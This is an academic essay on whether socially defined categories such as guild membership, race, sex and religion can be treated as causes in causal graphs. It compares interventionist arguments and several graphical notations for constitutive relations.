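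The ambiguity of a summary variable depends partly on which changes people can make. If the town passed a law giving every resident a licence, tools and a seat at meetings, "making everyone a member" would mean moving everyone to profile 111, with a chance of 0.5. The researcher could then ask about the law instead of membership.

### Side effects and disputed definitions

Different ways of changing a variable can also give different results because of side effects. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that "the effect of obesity on mortality" is not well defined because losing weight through exercise would lead to a different death rate than losing it through diet. Dong replies that exercise may also lower mortality in a way unrelated to weight. If so, researchers could try to measure that extra effect and subtract it, and obesity itself might still have a single effect.

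That remedy doesn't work for the guild. For a member with profile 110, the licence is part of what makes that person a member, not a side effect of becoming one. Subtracting its effect would therefore subtract part of what the researcher wants to study.

Dong identifies disagreement about the definition as another source of ambiguity. Suppose some guild members say that attendance shouldn't count and that a member must have both a licence and tools. On their definition, everybody who becomes a member ends up with a chance of 0.5, and setting C = 1 is no longer ambiguous. The two sides would disagree about the effect of membership while agreeing on every fact about hiring.

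Dong thinks race is in this position. If a person's race depends by definition on her ancestors' race, an intervention on hers must either change theirs too or break the link between them. Dong concludes that researchers should by default avoid using race as a cause, and that those who do should first say which concept of race they mean. Stating the concept would settle what the intervention changes, but the guild example shows that even a clearly defined category can be ambiguous.

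### Which way to draw the arrows

Perhaps the modeller can avoid these problems by choosing the right arrows. She could make membership a cause of the features, because members tend to have licences and tools. She could also make the features causes of membership, or put membership between the features and hiring. The table compares these three graphs in two cases, one where someone with profile 110 loses her licence and one where an intervention sets C = 0 for the whole population.

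| | Profile 110 loses her licence | Everybody's C set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| C → F → Y | Still a member; chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | Average chance 0.2 |
| F → C and F → Y | No longer a member; chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | Average chance stays at 0.3 |
| F → C → Y | No longer a member; chance falls from 0.4 to 0.2 | Average chance 0.2 |
| Correct answer | No longer a member; chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | Anything from 0.1 to 0.4, depending on how |

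If the graph has an arrow from C to the features, changing a feature cannot change C, because intervening on an effect does not change its causes. The graph therefore implies that a person who keeps only her tools is still a member. Dong's general rule is that the effect of one variable on another is undefined when the two are logically related, so the arrow from C to F1 does not represent an effect.

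This drawing doesn't fit the data either. If membership were a common cause of the features and nothing else connected them, the features would be independent among members. But every member without a licence has tools, while only two-thirds of members with a licence do. The features are independent in the general population, so the definition connects them among members.

As with race and social position, an arrow from membership to tools can still be correct if the variables refer to different times. For example, members might lend each other tools that count toward next year's membership.

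The graph with arrows from the features to both C and Y correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes a feature. The rule that anyone with at least two features is a member applies however a person got them, so for this purpose it works like a causal mechanism. But setting C to nonmember for everyone removes the rule and leaves the features alone, so half the population has at least two features and nobody is a member. The graph then implies that abolishing membership has no effect on hiring. Modularity fails here because replacing the equation for C changes what "member" means.

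This graph is still useful for someone who never needs to intervene on C, as long as she remembers which arrows represent definitions. Spirtes and Scheines draw these arrows in bold, which is one of several notations for definitional links.

A graph that puts membership between the features and hiring is right only if the employer considers nothing but membership. It implies that all members have the same chance of being hired, but the table of profiles shows that they do not. Even for an employer who considers only membership, the graph would allow an intervention that makes someone a member without changing any of her features.

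If the guild did keep a register, an entry in it would be separate from the defining features, like the tick on an application form, so the entry's direct effect on hiring would be well defined.

All these failures follow from the definition. They do not depend on the separate claim that employers interpret a licence or a set of tools differently when a guild member has it.

### Does the category do anything?

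The employer's formula includes only the licence and tools. Once we know those, knowing membership doesn't improve our prediction, so it is natural to think that only the features have an effect.

Philosophers call this the exclusion argument, which comes from debates about whether mental states cause anything. Jaegwon Kim supposed that a mental state supervenes on the brain, meaning it cannot change unless the brain changes. If the brain state is already enough to make an arm move, the mental state seems to contribute nothing further to the movement. It could be a second sufficient cause, as when two guards shoot the same prisoner, but it would be strange if that happened every time anyone raised an arm. Kim concluded that mental states either are physical states or do not cause the movement.

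Several philosophers hoped that Woodward's theory would avoid this conclusion, since it requires only that a cause make a difference when somebody intervenes on it. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argued that the theory leads to the same conclusion, and from weaker premises than Kim's. Applied to the guild, his argument starts from the requirement that an intervention on membership affect hiring only through membership. Nobody can change membership without changing a feature. The licence and tools affect hiring by routes of their own, so changing either of them does not count as an intervention on membership. Changing attendance does count, because attendance has no route of its own to hiring, but it doesn't change the chance of getting the job, so membership causes nothing.

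Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that the argument is wrong about what we should hold fixed. We control for other variables to rule out rival explanations, and a person's licence and tools are not a rival explanation to her membership, because they are what it consists in. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable should also change the lower-level one, in a way that fits the higher-level change. Total cholesterol makes this plausible. Nobody would object to a trial on the ground that its drug had altered LDL or HDL, because there is no other way to alter the total.

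The exclusion argument itself is also open to doubt. A licence consists of other things, such as an official's decision and a signature. If constituents always prevent the whole from having an effect of its own, the licence has no effect on hiring either, and the same goes for whatever makes up the signature.

Baumgartner finds the weakened theory inadequate because it either doesn't apply to higher-level causes of lower-level effects or makes claims about them meaningless. In *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, Baetu objects that experimenters who change two variables at once cannot tell which one produced the result. Calling one of them "only" a constituent doesn't remove that uncertainty, and researchers often do not know in advance which links are definitional. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and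 Sekatskaya (2024) set out what they consider the strongest interventionist version of the argument and then propose a way to overcome it.

Woodward's reply seems right about the guild, where everybody knows which features define membership. It allows membership to be a cause, because some ways of becoming a member change a person's chance of getting the job. But it leaves open how large the effect is, because different ways of becoming a member still give different results. To determine the size, we would need an employer who treats all members alike, or a decision about which way of becoming a member matters.

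Baetu's objection has more force for race, because the constituents of race are in dispute. Suppose a lender turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. On a thin account of race, neighbourhood is separate from race, so a researcher can hold it fixed to find a direct effect of race. On Taylor's account, race includes housing, so by Woodward's reply she should not hold neighbourhood fixed.

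## Ways of drawing constitutive relations in a graph

A researcher who includes both race and neighbourhood in a graph needs a way to show that the link between them may hold by definition. Spirtes and Scheines use bold arrows for this. A notation is more useful if it also has rules about which interventions make sense and which variables should be independent. Several groups have proposed notations, some for social categories and others for unrelated problems, such as diet and bathtubs. The guild example is a good test for all of them because everyone agrees on what makes someone a member.

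### Circular arrowheads

Bynum and colleagues mark constitutive relations with a circular arrowhead instead of the usual pointed one. They link two features of the same category in both directions because they think such features define each other simultaneously. They call this a constitutive cycle, and their example of a possible pair is race and socioeconomic history. Ordinary arrows could not replace the circles, because a causal graph cannot contain a loop and a single arrow in either direction would misdescribe the relation.

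The circles come with no rules for calculation. They mean that the researcher should not use the graph. Bynum and colleagues avoid the circles by leaving the category out of the graph and including at most one constitutive feature, and only if an intervention on that feature makes sense. The researcher then uses the category only to sort people into groups and compare their outcomes.

### When constitution makes a cycle

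Constitutive relations do not always create a cycle. A licence helps make someone a guild member, but being a member is not part of what a licence is, and a licence and a set of tools do not define each other, so arrows from the three features to membership form no cycle. Haslanger's definition of a woman also creates no cycle, since none of her three conditions uses the word "woman".

Catholicism is a harder case. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that anyone can say what belief in the resurrection is apart from Catholic institutions, or what "Catholic" means apart from that belief. Papal infallibility is a better example, since Protestants also believe in the resurrection. The doctrine and the Church do help to define each other, because nobody could state the doctrine without mentioning an office of the Church, and on their view the Church would not be the same without the doctrine.

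With race, the answer can depend on how the researcher measures a feature. A street address is the same whatever races people recognise. But a neighbourhood counts as a "Black neighbourhood" partly because of the race of its residents, so if living in one is also part of being Black, the definitions are circular. Recording median income or distance from the city centre instead avoids this problem, even on a thick account.

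The one-feature rule is therefore stricter than it needs to be when constitution runs one way. All eight combinations of the guild's features are possible, so a graph with all three features and no membership variable would be sound, but the rule forbids it. Following the rule can also bias an estimate. Suppose richer families pay for both licences and tools, so that 80% of people with a licence own tools and only 20% of the others do. People with a licence would then be hired 36 percentage points more often, although the licence itself adds only 30. The researcher could correct this by holding tools fixed, but the rule forbids that because tools are a second constitutive feature.

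### Deterministic nodes

Epidemiologists face a similar problem with variables that they calculate from other variables, such as total energy intake or body mass index. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs*, by Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2024), recommends four marks:

- a double outline around a variable that its parents fully determine
- double-lined arrows into it
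- dashed arrows out of it, since it has no effect beyond that of its parents
- a dashed box around the variable and its parents if they occur at the same time

The double lines come from an earlier paper, *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data*, which used them to connect a baby's birth weight to the label "macrosomia", meaning an unusually large baby.

For the guild, double-lined arrows would run from the three features to membership. The graph has no loop, but Berrie and colleagues admit that when a whole and its parts occur together, they can be drawn in several ways. They draw arrows from parts to whole because they find this intuitive.

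D-separation is the standard rule for reading off which independences follow from a graph. Two variables can be associated only if an open path of arrows joins them, whichever way the arrows point. Holding fixed a variable in the middle of a path closes the path, unless the variable is a collider, meaning that two arrows on the path point into it, as licence and tools both point to membership. A collider closes the path by itself, and holding it or one of its effects fixed opens the path, which is why licences and tools are associated among members.

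The ordinary rule misses some independences when one variable fully determines another. Suppose that a tavern and a bookshop both give discounts to guild members but sometimes make mistakes. If we hold fixed the three features that determine membership, but not membership itself, the path between the discounts through membership counts as open. But anyone who knows the features already knows whether the person is a member, so learning whether the tavern gave a discount doesn't help them predict whether the bookshop did.

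Verma and Pearl (1988), in *Causal Networks*, proposed closing a path if the variables held fixed determine a variable on it. Geiger, Verma and Pearl worked out the exact rule in 1990 and called it D-separation, with a capital D. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, proves that it is equivalent to a simple procedure. The procedure starts with the set of variables held fixed and keeps adding deterministic variables whose parents are all in the set until there are none left to add. It then applies ordinary d-separation to the enlarged set.

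The extended rule helps to explain the zero coefficient on guild membership. Suppose the graph for the employer who adds 10 points for anyone with at least two features has an arrow from membership to hiring. Fixing the three features also fixes membership, so the rule implies that membership and hiring are independent given the features, despite the arrow. This independence holds whatever the employer does, so finding it in data is no evidence that an employer ignores membership.

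The double lines show that the features determine membership, but they don't show how. Someone who knows that a member has no licence can infer that she has tools and attends meetings, but this follows from the two-out-of-three rule, which is not in the graph. Similarly, total cholesterol and LDL together determine HDL, but D-separation doesn't treat HDL as determined, because it counts a variable as determined only if its parents are fixed.

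For interventions, Berrie and colleagues advise researchers to draw the whole and all its parts first, then choose explicitly which to study. The full drawing can show whether an intervention on the whole is ambiguous. In their example, the number of cigarettes a person smokes per day determines whether she counts as a smoker. They draw a dashed arrow from "smoker" to Alzheimer's disease and a separate arrow from the number of cigarettes to the disease. If the number affects the disease through that second arrow, "smoker" covers people at different levels of risk, and its effect is a poorly defined average. Likewise, an arrow from the licence straight to hiring suggests that making someone a member is an ambiguous intervention. If an employer treated all members alike, the graph would have an arrow to hiring from membership but none from the licence.

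The drawing also shows that holding the whole fixed changes the question. Nutrition researchers, for example, often study carbohydrates while holding total energy constant, so eating more carbohydrates means eating less protein or fat. Similarly, if we compare only guild members, the gap between those with and without a licence is about 27 points instead of 30, because all members without a licence have tools, which make up for part of the difference.

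Another example from Berrie and colleagues bears more directly on race. Metabolic syndrome is a diagnosis that combines waist size, blood fats, blood pressure and blood sugar, and these components may change at different times. A large waist can lead to sleep apnoea, which can raise blood sugar, so apnoea is partly an effect of the syndrome and partly a cause of it. Holding apnoea fixed removes part of the effect of waist size, but not holding it fixed distorts the estimated effect of blood sugar. They conclude that researchers cannot identify the effect of the syndrome on heart disease in such a case.

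Thick accounts of race have the same structure. Ancestry is settled before birth, and housing changes through life. Schooling comes between them, since teachers may respond to a child's appearance and her education later affects where she can afford to live, so a single variable for race has no correct position before or after schooling. This problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the definition of race.

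### Supervenience arrows

Philosophers of mind usually draw the dependence of mental states on brain states in a diagram that has two brain states at successive times, an arrow from the first to the second, and a mental state above each. Lines from each brain state to its mental state represent supervenience. They dispute whether any arrows should start from the first mental state.

*Antireductionist Interventionism* (Stern and Eva 2020) explains why ordinary causal arrows don't fit the vertical lines that represent constitutive relations. Causal graphs rely on the Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of everything except its effects once its direct causes are fixed. A person's current psychology and brain state are correlated, so the condition requires either a causal arrow between them or a common cause. But nobody can manipulate the two separately, which must be possible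 for a cause and its effect.

Supervenience produces the same pattern of independences as causation. If a surface's subatomic structure fixes both its colour and its electrical conductivity, then once we know the structure, we learn nothing more about conductivity from the colour. Stern and Eva therefore let an arrow mean either that one variable causes another or that the second supervenes on the first. They consider only supervenience that runs one way, so it creates no cycles. The guild's graph then has ordinary arrows from the features to membership, and the Markov condition applies as usual.

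Gebharter (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and Causal Bayes Nets*, had already argued that supervenience "formally" behaves like causation, and concluded that the exclusion argument is valid in such graphs. He uses a second assumption, minimality, which rules out any arrow that one could delete without violating the Markov condition. In the guild, once every feature has its own arrow to hiring, an arrow from membership is redundant, so minimality removes it and membership causes nothing.

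This result depends on which arrows are already in the graph. The employer in the example hires 40% of members and 20% of non-members, whatever their features. A graph with arrows from the three features to hiring, and none from membership, satisfies both conditions. So does a graph with arrows from the features to membership and from membership alone to hiring. Minimality therefore gives no reason to prefer either graph, although only the second shows membership as a cause.

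The main argument for minimality also fails for the variables that the exclusion argument is about. Stern and Eva report a proof by Zhang and Spirtes that anyone who defines causes by interventions must accept minimality, but the proof assumes that every combination of values has a nonzero probability, and half the combinations in the guild are impossible. *Bayesian Networks and Causal Ecumenism* also rejects Gebharter's argument and holds that these graphs allow an event to have causes at several levels of detail. Gebharter and Sekatskaya later proposed a weaker, probabilistic kind of supervenience that leaves room for mental causes, but this wouldn't help with the guild, where the features fully determine membership.

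If a graph uses the same arrow for constitutive and causal relations, a researcher who sees only the graph cannot tell which arrows she may cut. She needs a separate rule, such as Woodward's requirement that a category's features change along with membership in it.

### Models with constraints

A definition can also be written as a constraint instead of an arrow. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) adds a list of the possible combinations of values to the variables and equations of a structural causal model. For the guild, the list contains the eight combinations of features and membership that the definition allows. Membership needs no equation, because the constraint fixes it.

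A statement about an intervention is true if it holds in every permitted combination of values that also satisfies the remaining equations. If there are no such combinations, every statement about the intervention counts as true. In one of their examples, a patient's temperature is 35°C, and the model contains both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we set Fahrenheit to 104 and leave the equation for Celsius in place, Celsius stays at 35 and no permitted combination remains. It is then "true" both that the patient has heatstroke and that she does not. To avoid being misled, a researcher must check that at least one outcome is possible.

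Beckers and colleagues solve the problem with an operation called disconnection, which removes a variable's equation so that only the constraints limit its value. If we disconnect Celsius and set Fahrenheit to 104, Celsius becomes 40 and the patient has heatstroke. Disconnection also specifies how an intervention happens. Consider an applicant who has a licence but no tools and does not attend meetings:

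| Intervention | Possible outcomes | Chance of getting the job |
|---|---|---|
| Set membership to 1, disconnect nothing | None | Undefined |
| Set membership to 1, disconnect tools | She gets tools | 0.5 |
| Set membership to 1, disconnect attendance | She attends meetings | 0.4 |
| Set membership to 1, disconnect both | She does either or both | 0.5 or 0.4 |

The last row is an ambiguous intervention, and the model shows all its outcomes. Beckers and colleagues also give a complete set of axioms for models with finitely many variables and values, from which one can derive every statement about interventions that holds in all such models. One axiom makes disconnection easy to calculate by hand, because disconnecting a variable amounts to trying each of its possible values in turn and keeping the permitted results.

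A constraint has no direction, so it can represent mutual definition without difficulty. But the model therefore cannot show which thing constitutes which, and it treats the link between a licence and membership like the link between pounds and kilograms. The paper offers no graph, so it has no rule for reading off independences.

The list can depend on background variables, so a modeller could include one for the definition in force, such as "two of three" or "licence and tools", and then compare two guilds with different rules. But she would still have to work out how the employer would respond if membership meant something different.

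Mooij's graphs have two kinds of node, one for variables and one for equations, and each intervention specifies which equation it replaces. His main example is a bathtub in which the water level has settled. Someone could fix the depth by cutting down the side so that the tub overflows, which changes the outflow, or by sealing the tub when it is full, which leaves the outflow equal to the inflow. The depth is the same in both cases, but the first intervention replaces the equation that balances inflow and outflow, and the second replaces the one that links depth to pressure.

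For total cholesterol, the same notation distinguishes raising the total through HDL from raising it through LDL, because each option replaces a different equation and keeps the definition of the total. The notation also shows when someone replaces the definition itself. Mooij also gives a separation rule that accounts for determined variables. The guild example fits less well, because his rule requires the equations to have exactly one solution. If we make everyone a member by replacing the equation for tools, the equations have no solution for someone with neither a licence nor a record of attendance, and two solutions for someone with both.

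### Constitutive diagrams

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann care most about how the meaning of a category would change if its constituents changed, which none of these notations represents. They propose constitutive diagrams, which would show how practices, beliefs and social relations make a category what it is. They model these diagrams on the picture of a water molecule, whose bonds explain why water has its properties.

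The diagrams would also serve a different purpose. With a causal graph of Catholicism, a researcher can replace Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a temple for every Catholic and calculate the result as if "Catholic" still meant the same thing. She would use a constitutive diagram to ask instead what "Catholic" would mean after such a change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that if interventions could change the meaning of a category, graphs that include it would contain loops, because changing an "effect" would change its supposed cause.

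Their paper does not specify what a line in these diagrams means, how to represent a change or which independences follow. They compare the proposal with Pearl's early work, in which new kinds of diagram made new questions answerable, but Pearl's diagrams were useful because they came with such rules. For now, a constitutive diagram can make a researcher's view of race explicit, so that others can dispute it, but nobody can use one to calculate whether an employer discriminates. That would require an empirical claim, probably hard to test, about how employers' responses depend on a category's whole set of constituents.

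### The notations compared

The table applies each notation to the applicant who has only a licence, whose chance of getting the job is 0.4.

| Notation | How it shows the definition | Chance if she becomes a member | Are membership and hiring independent once the features are fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular arrowheads (Bynum and colleagues) | Circles in place of arrowheads | No answer, since the rule excludes membership | No rule |
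| Deterministic nodes (Berrie and colleagues) | Double-lined arrows from features to membership | Depends on the features, so the researcher must choose what to study | Yes, by D-separation |
| Supervenience arrows (Stern and Eva) | Ordinary arrows with a second meaning | 0.4 if she cuts the arrows as usual; 0.5 or 0.4 if the features must change too | Yes, if membership has no arrow to hiring |
| Constraints (Beckers and colleagues) | List of permitted combinations | 0.5 through tools, 0.4 through attendance | No graph to read it from |
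| Equation nodes (Mooij) | A node for the definition | 0.5 or 0.4, depending on the equation replaced, but not solvable for every applicant | Yes, by a similar separation rule |
| Constitutive diagrams (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann) | Not specified | No rule | No rule |

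## The argument that sex and race are not separable causes

The guild has an agreed rule for membership, and the rule makes half of the combinations in the data impossible. Sex and race have no such rule. Some women apply to mathematics departments and some Black families live in mostly white suburbs, so a large data set can contain every combination that a researcher needs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that causal graphs of sex and race go wrong all the same. Their argument has four steps:

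1. Each arrow in a modular graph stands for a mechanism that could change while all the others stayed as they were.
2. Much of what these graphs show as effects of sex, such as the different departments that men and women choose, is part of what sex is as a social status.
3. Changing something that makes up a social category changes the category itself.
4. After such a change, nobody can assume that the category would go on having its other effects.

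Both sides accept the claim about arrows because it restates modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply it to a graph from Pearl's textbook *Causality*, in which an applicant's sex influences her career objectives, her choice of department and the admissions decision. Anyone who draws this graph assumes that sex could stop influencing career objectives and still influence the decision exactly as before. They also assume that a person's sex is a trait, like shoe size, that exists apart from all these influences, and that a sex is just the set of people who share that trait.

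### Moving Mass to Saturday

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion, because few people think that being Catholic is a bodily trait. Suppose that a researcher wants to know the effect of being Catholic on some outcome and has data on belief in the resurrection, belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass. She could draw arrows from these to "Catholic", treating them as causes, or from "Catholic" to them, treating them as effects. Standard advice is to hold them fixed in the first case but not in the second. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject both graphs, because they regard these beliefs and practices as constituents of being Catholic.

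They imagine moving every Catholic from Sunday Mass to a Saturday service at a temple. In the graph, this intervention replaces only the equation for attendance, so "Catholic" keeps its connections with the seven sacraments, infant baptism and the Pope. They find this absurd, because a church whose members all kept the Jewish Sabbath would not be the Catholic Church as we know it.

The example is persuasive partly because the change is so large. When the Church let priests say Mass in local languages instead of Latin in the 1960s, hardly anyone concluded that Catholicism had become a different religion. The third step therefore needs some account of how much change is too much. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare the change to taking a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, but nobody knows the limits of Catholicism as exactly as chemists know those of water. In places, they claim only that such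 changes risk altering the category's meaning, which is easier to defend and still enough to cast doubt on the calculation.

The problem differs from the one in the guild example, as some invented figures show. Suppose that an employer knows whether each applicant is Catholic and whether they go to Mass, and invites applicants to interview at these rates:

| | Goes to Mass | Does not go |
|---|---|---|
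| Catholic | 30% | 40% |
| Not Catholic | 35% | 50% |

All four kinds of people exist, including non-Catholics who go to Mass with a Catholic spouse. The direct effect of being Catholic is −5 points for people who go to Mass and −10 for those who don't. In the guild example, the corresponding effects were undefined.

Now suppose that all Catholics stop going to Mass. The 40% in the table is the rate for someone the employer regards as a lapsed Catholic, and people can lapse only from a practice that others keep up. The employer might now treat all Catholics as he treated the devout, or he might stop caring who is Catholic, and we can't determine which from the table.

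The guild calculation fails for a logical reason, whereas the Catholic one fails because people's responses might change. The guild problem would arise even if nobody in the town cared about the guild, but the problem Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe arises only for categories that mean something to people.

### Mathematics and men

At Berkeley, the pattern of applications has the same constitutive role as Sunday Mass. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write that "math is a male-y thing", meaning both that more men than women apply to mathematics departments and that the people who make decisions associate mathematics with men. If a graph has one arrow from sex to department and another from sex to admission, a researcher should be able to separate the committees' response to sex from the pattern of applications. They argue that this is impossible because the pattern is part of what the committees are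 responding to.

They also question why anyone would want to know how committees would treat women if as many women as men applied to mathematics. Even if we could calculate this, the result would describe a world in which mathematics was no longer male-y, while the question was whether committees discriminate in the actual world.

This objection applies to some effects better than others. The natural indirect effect and the controlled direct effect change where women apply. But the natural direct effect, which Pearl recommends for detecting discrimination, does not change where anyone applies, so mathematics remains mostly male. Rejecting this effect as well requires showing that something goes wrong even when a committee reads a single woman's application as a man's.

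### Eddie Murphy as a white man

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, tries to show that race is not a separable cause. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up, goes about New York as "Mr. White", and receives a free newspaper from a shopkeeper and a $50,000 bank loan without collateral, credit or identification. Researchers do something similar in audit studies, where they present decision makers with applicants who differ only in a sign of race. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such studies can produce evidence of discrimination, but denies that they do so by measuring the effect of race alone.

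Many statisticians deny that a person's race can be a cause, because nobody can change it at the moment of a police stop or a job interview. Kohler-Hausmann thinks they mistake a theoretical problem for a practical one. She compares asking about the effect of race to asking how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in place of Donald Trump's would have affected the number of passengers on Washington's Metro. We cannot change only the inauguration, because a different president requires a different election. In the same way, a white Eddie Murphy would have had a different life, with different schooling, speech and perhaps humour. She also asks what it would mean to measure the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay after removing each country's history, institutions and language.

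Researchers usually try to avoid this problem by studying how decision makers respond to the race they perceive, which leaves the applicant's past unchanged. Kohler-Hausmann replies that the same problem reappears in the decision maker's mind. Suppose a researcher tries to equalise the education of a Black and a white applicant by giving each a high school diploma. Segregation and neglect have made schools in Black neighbourhoods worse on average, so an employer may read the two diplomas differently. If the Black applicant's diploma comes from a well-known white school, the employer may make other assumptions, for instance about affirmative action. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that any version of the diploma is neutral.

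The model can accommodate the difference in how employers read diplomas, because the equation for the decision can have any shape and so can allow a diploma to count for more beside a white name than beside a Black one. Race then has a different direct effect for each kind of diploma, just as sex had a different direct effect in each department. But Kohler-Hausmann's example does undermine the description of the result as the effect of "race alone", because the researcher compared a Black and a white applicant with formally similar papers, and someone had to decide which papers to make similar.

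This decision can settle a court case. In *United States v. Lamar* (2015), none of the 95 defendants in 18 robbery stings in New York was white. The judge still refused to order the government to disclose its records, partly because the defendants could not point to a white person who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers and had been left alone by the agents. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted an expert report in the case, thinks that courts looking for "similarly situated" white people are making a moral choice, without admitting it, about which differences between racial groups an official may fairly act on.

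She therefore calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a concept, such as chivalry, that both describes an action and judges it. On her account, to detect discrimination we need to know what race is in a given society and have a moral view about which decisions are fair given that, and measuring an effect cannot replace either.

### Difference and all else being equal

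Hu (2026), in *Racial difference and difference-making*, describes a general tension in treating race as a cause. Most scholars now think that social differences between racial groups are part of the definition of race. But on the leading accounts of causation, a cause makes a difference when other things are equal, so researchers who study race as a cause have to remove the differences that define it. Hu wants to resolve this tension without giving up causal research on race, a milder aim than Kohler-Hausmann's (2019).

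The tension is less serious for individuals than for whole groups. Two people with equal wealth, schooling and addresses can be of different races, so a comparison can hold these things equal. This would be impossible if race were like membership of the guild. Leavitt (2026) points out in *Which Effect of Race?* that nearly every account of race bases membership on descent, actual or presumed. A white man arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, is still white. Leavitt calls such a case "atypical, not ill-defined". But if two groups did not differ at all in wealth, schooling or treatment, a thick constructionist might well deny that they were races.

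Leavitt also rejects the assumption that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. One can compare how a prosecutor would respond to a Black man arrested in Brownsville and to a white man arrested on the rich and mostly white Upper East Side. The two cases differ in more than race, but the comparison is still causal because it is between two responses by the same prosecutor. This removes the conflict between race and causation in principle, but the researcher must still choose which differences to keep.

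Hu's *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020) had shown that the size of a direct effect depends on which variables a researcher includes in the graph. Suppose two researchers agree that race affects wages partly because employers and custom steer Black and white workers into different parts of the labour market. One includes the worker's place in the labour market as a variable, and the other leaves it out, treating it as part of how race affects wages. The first gets a smaller direct effect, because some of the influence runs through the extra variable. If discrimination is the direct effect, the two disagree about how much discrimination there is even though they agree about every cause. A researcher could shrink the direct effect to nothing by adding variables.

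As Hu acknowledges, any direct effect depends on which variables the graph includes, and researchers usually treat this as harmless. The direct effect of a match on a fire, for example, depends on whether the graph includes the heat of the flame. The dependence matters more for sex and race, because people read their direct effects as measures of wrongdoing.

### One applicant or the whole institution

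A modeller could accept much of this and still say that she needs to change only one applicant, not the Church or the universities. She wants to know whether a committee would have admitted this woman if it had believed she was a man, and changing one application form does not change the social meaning of mathematics.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that individual changes are easy to imagine. For example, a researcher could tell an employer that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and see how the employer responds. But they argue that this test does not separate the effect of being Catholic from the effect of the doctrine, because the doctrine still helps define Catholicism whatever one member believes. They add that researchers care about individuals like Clara, the lapsed Catholic, only as evidence of how features and categories generally relate.

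This answer works for the effect of changing one applicant's form at a time, but not necessarily for the effect of changing them all at once. Statisticians often assume no interference, meaning that what happens to one person does not depend on anyone else's treatment. Under that assumption, averaging the single changes gives the same answer as changing all the forms together. With sex, the two answers can differ. If every woman who applied to Berkeley had put "male" on her form, the committees would have seen no women at all, and nobody knows what they would have done. The average of the single changes still makes sense, because each of them takes place in the world as it is. The notation do(S = man) does not distinguish between the two effects.

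To find out whether a committee discriminated, we only need to consider changing one person's sex or race, so the appeal to the institution does not defeat the inquiry. It also does not matter that the committee's response to one woman depends on what everyone believes about women, because every cause depends on background conditions. Striking a match, for example, lights it only if there is oxygen.

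Many claims about society, however, require imagining the change in everybody. Phenomenal World's essay gives the example of a claim that some percentage of the racial gap in police killings would remain if Black people had the same incomes as white people. The calculation uses the way police treat Black people now, when Black people are poorer on average. Hu asks why police would behave the same way if that were no longer true, and whether being Black would mean the same thing. The question about police behaviour is enough to put the percentage in doubt, and it could be answered without settling what being Black means.

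### Carburettors

Doubts about modularity arose before the debate over social categories. Cartwright raised them about the carburettor, and the economist James Heckman made a similar complaint. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report that Pearl replied to both that an intervention needs no physical tool, because the theorist can imagine someone grabbing one object and stopping it.

Replacing one equation on paper is a good answer to someone who objects only that we have no practical way to make the change, as with moving the moon. It is a weaker answer to Cartwright, who doubts that the other equations would still be true after the change, because it assumes that they would.

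Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that social categories are an even worse case, because intervening on a category changes what it is. A careful modeller can avoid part of this difficulty. If "Catholic" in her data means that a priest baptised the person into the Catholic Church, the word keeps its meaning and applies to the same people even after they all start going to a temple on Saturdays. But no definition, however modest, can guarantee that employers, neighbours and families would go on treating baptised people as they do now, so that part of the argument still holds.

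Although Heckman complained about modularity, he also criticised the statistician Paul Holland for calling the causal effects of race and gender meaningless. He thought Holland had confused estimating an effect from data with defining it. Kohler-Hausmann cites this distinction with approval, and her own objection is about definition. She doubts that anyone has said what the change in race is supposed to be.

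Woodward, whose test for separate mechanisms she and Hu use in their joint paper, now partly supports her on this. In *Race as a Cause* (Woodward, 2026), he finds that claims about race causing income or educational attainment involve violations of modularity, ambiguous interventions and unclear counterfactuals. He recommends studying the particular economic and social mechanisms that put racial groups at a disadvantage. If a landlord turns away Black tenants, for example, we can ask what would happen if he stopped, without first asking what race in general causes. But Woodward defends causal analysis as central to dealing with racial inequality, and does not conclude that a different kind of diagram should replace it.

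### How much belongs in a race

The argument depends most on its second step, that patterns such as department choice are part of the category, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend this step least. They say that a systematic case for constructionism is beyond the scope of their paper. They claim only that papal infallibility is not modular if it helps to make up Catholicism, and they offer no way of telling constituents from effects. Someone could therefore accept the rest of the argument and still deny that department choice is part of what sex is.

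Kohler-Hausmann gives a fuller argument for race, describing how slavery, colonisation, immigration law and Jim Crow created the racial categories that Americans now take for granted. But this history shows only that the categories are causally constructed, as a watch is. To show that they are constitutively constructed, she also needs the claim that race is a system of social meanings and not a trait. Thin constructionists accept the history but reject that claim.

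They can also object that a thick account counts too much as part of race. If low wages, poor schools and harsh policing are all part of being Black in America, it is hard to see how being Black could explain any of them. Hu accepts something close to this in the Phenomenal World essay. She holds that the same relations of domination help to make up both race and class, so anyone who divides an injustice between the two misunderstands both. That is a serious drawback, because people have reason to ask whether raising incomes would reduce police killings more than retraining officers would. But they could compare those two policies directly, without assigning a percentage each to race and class.

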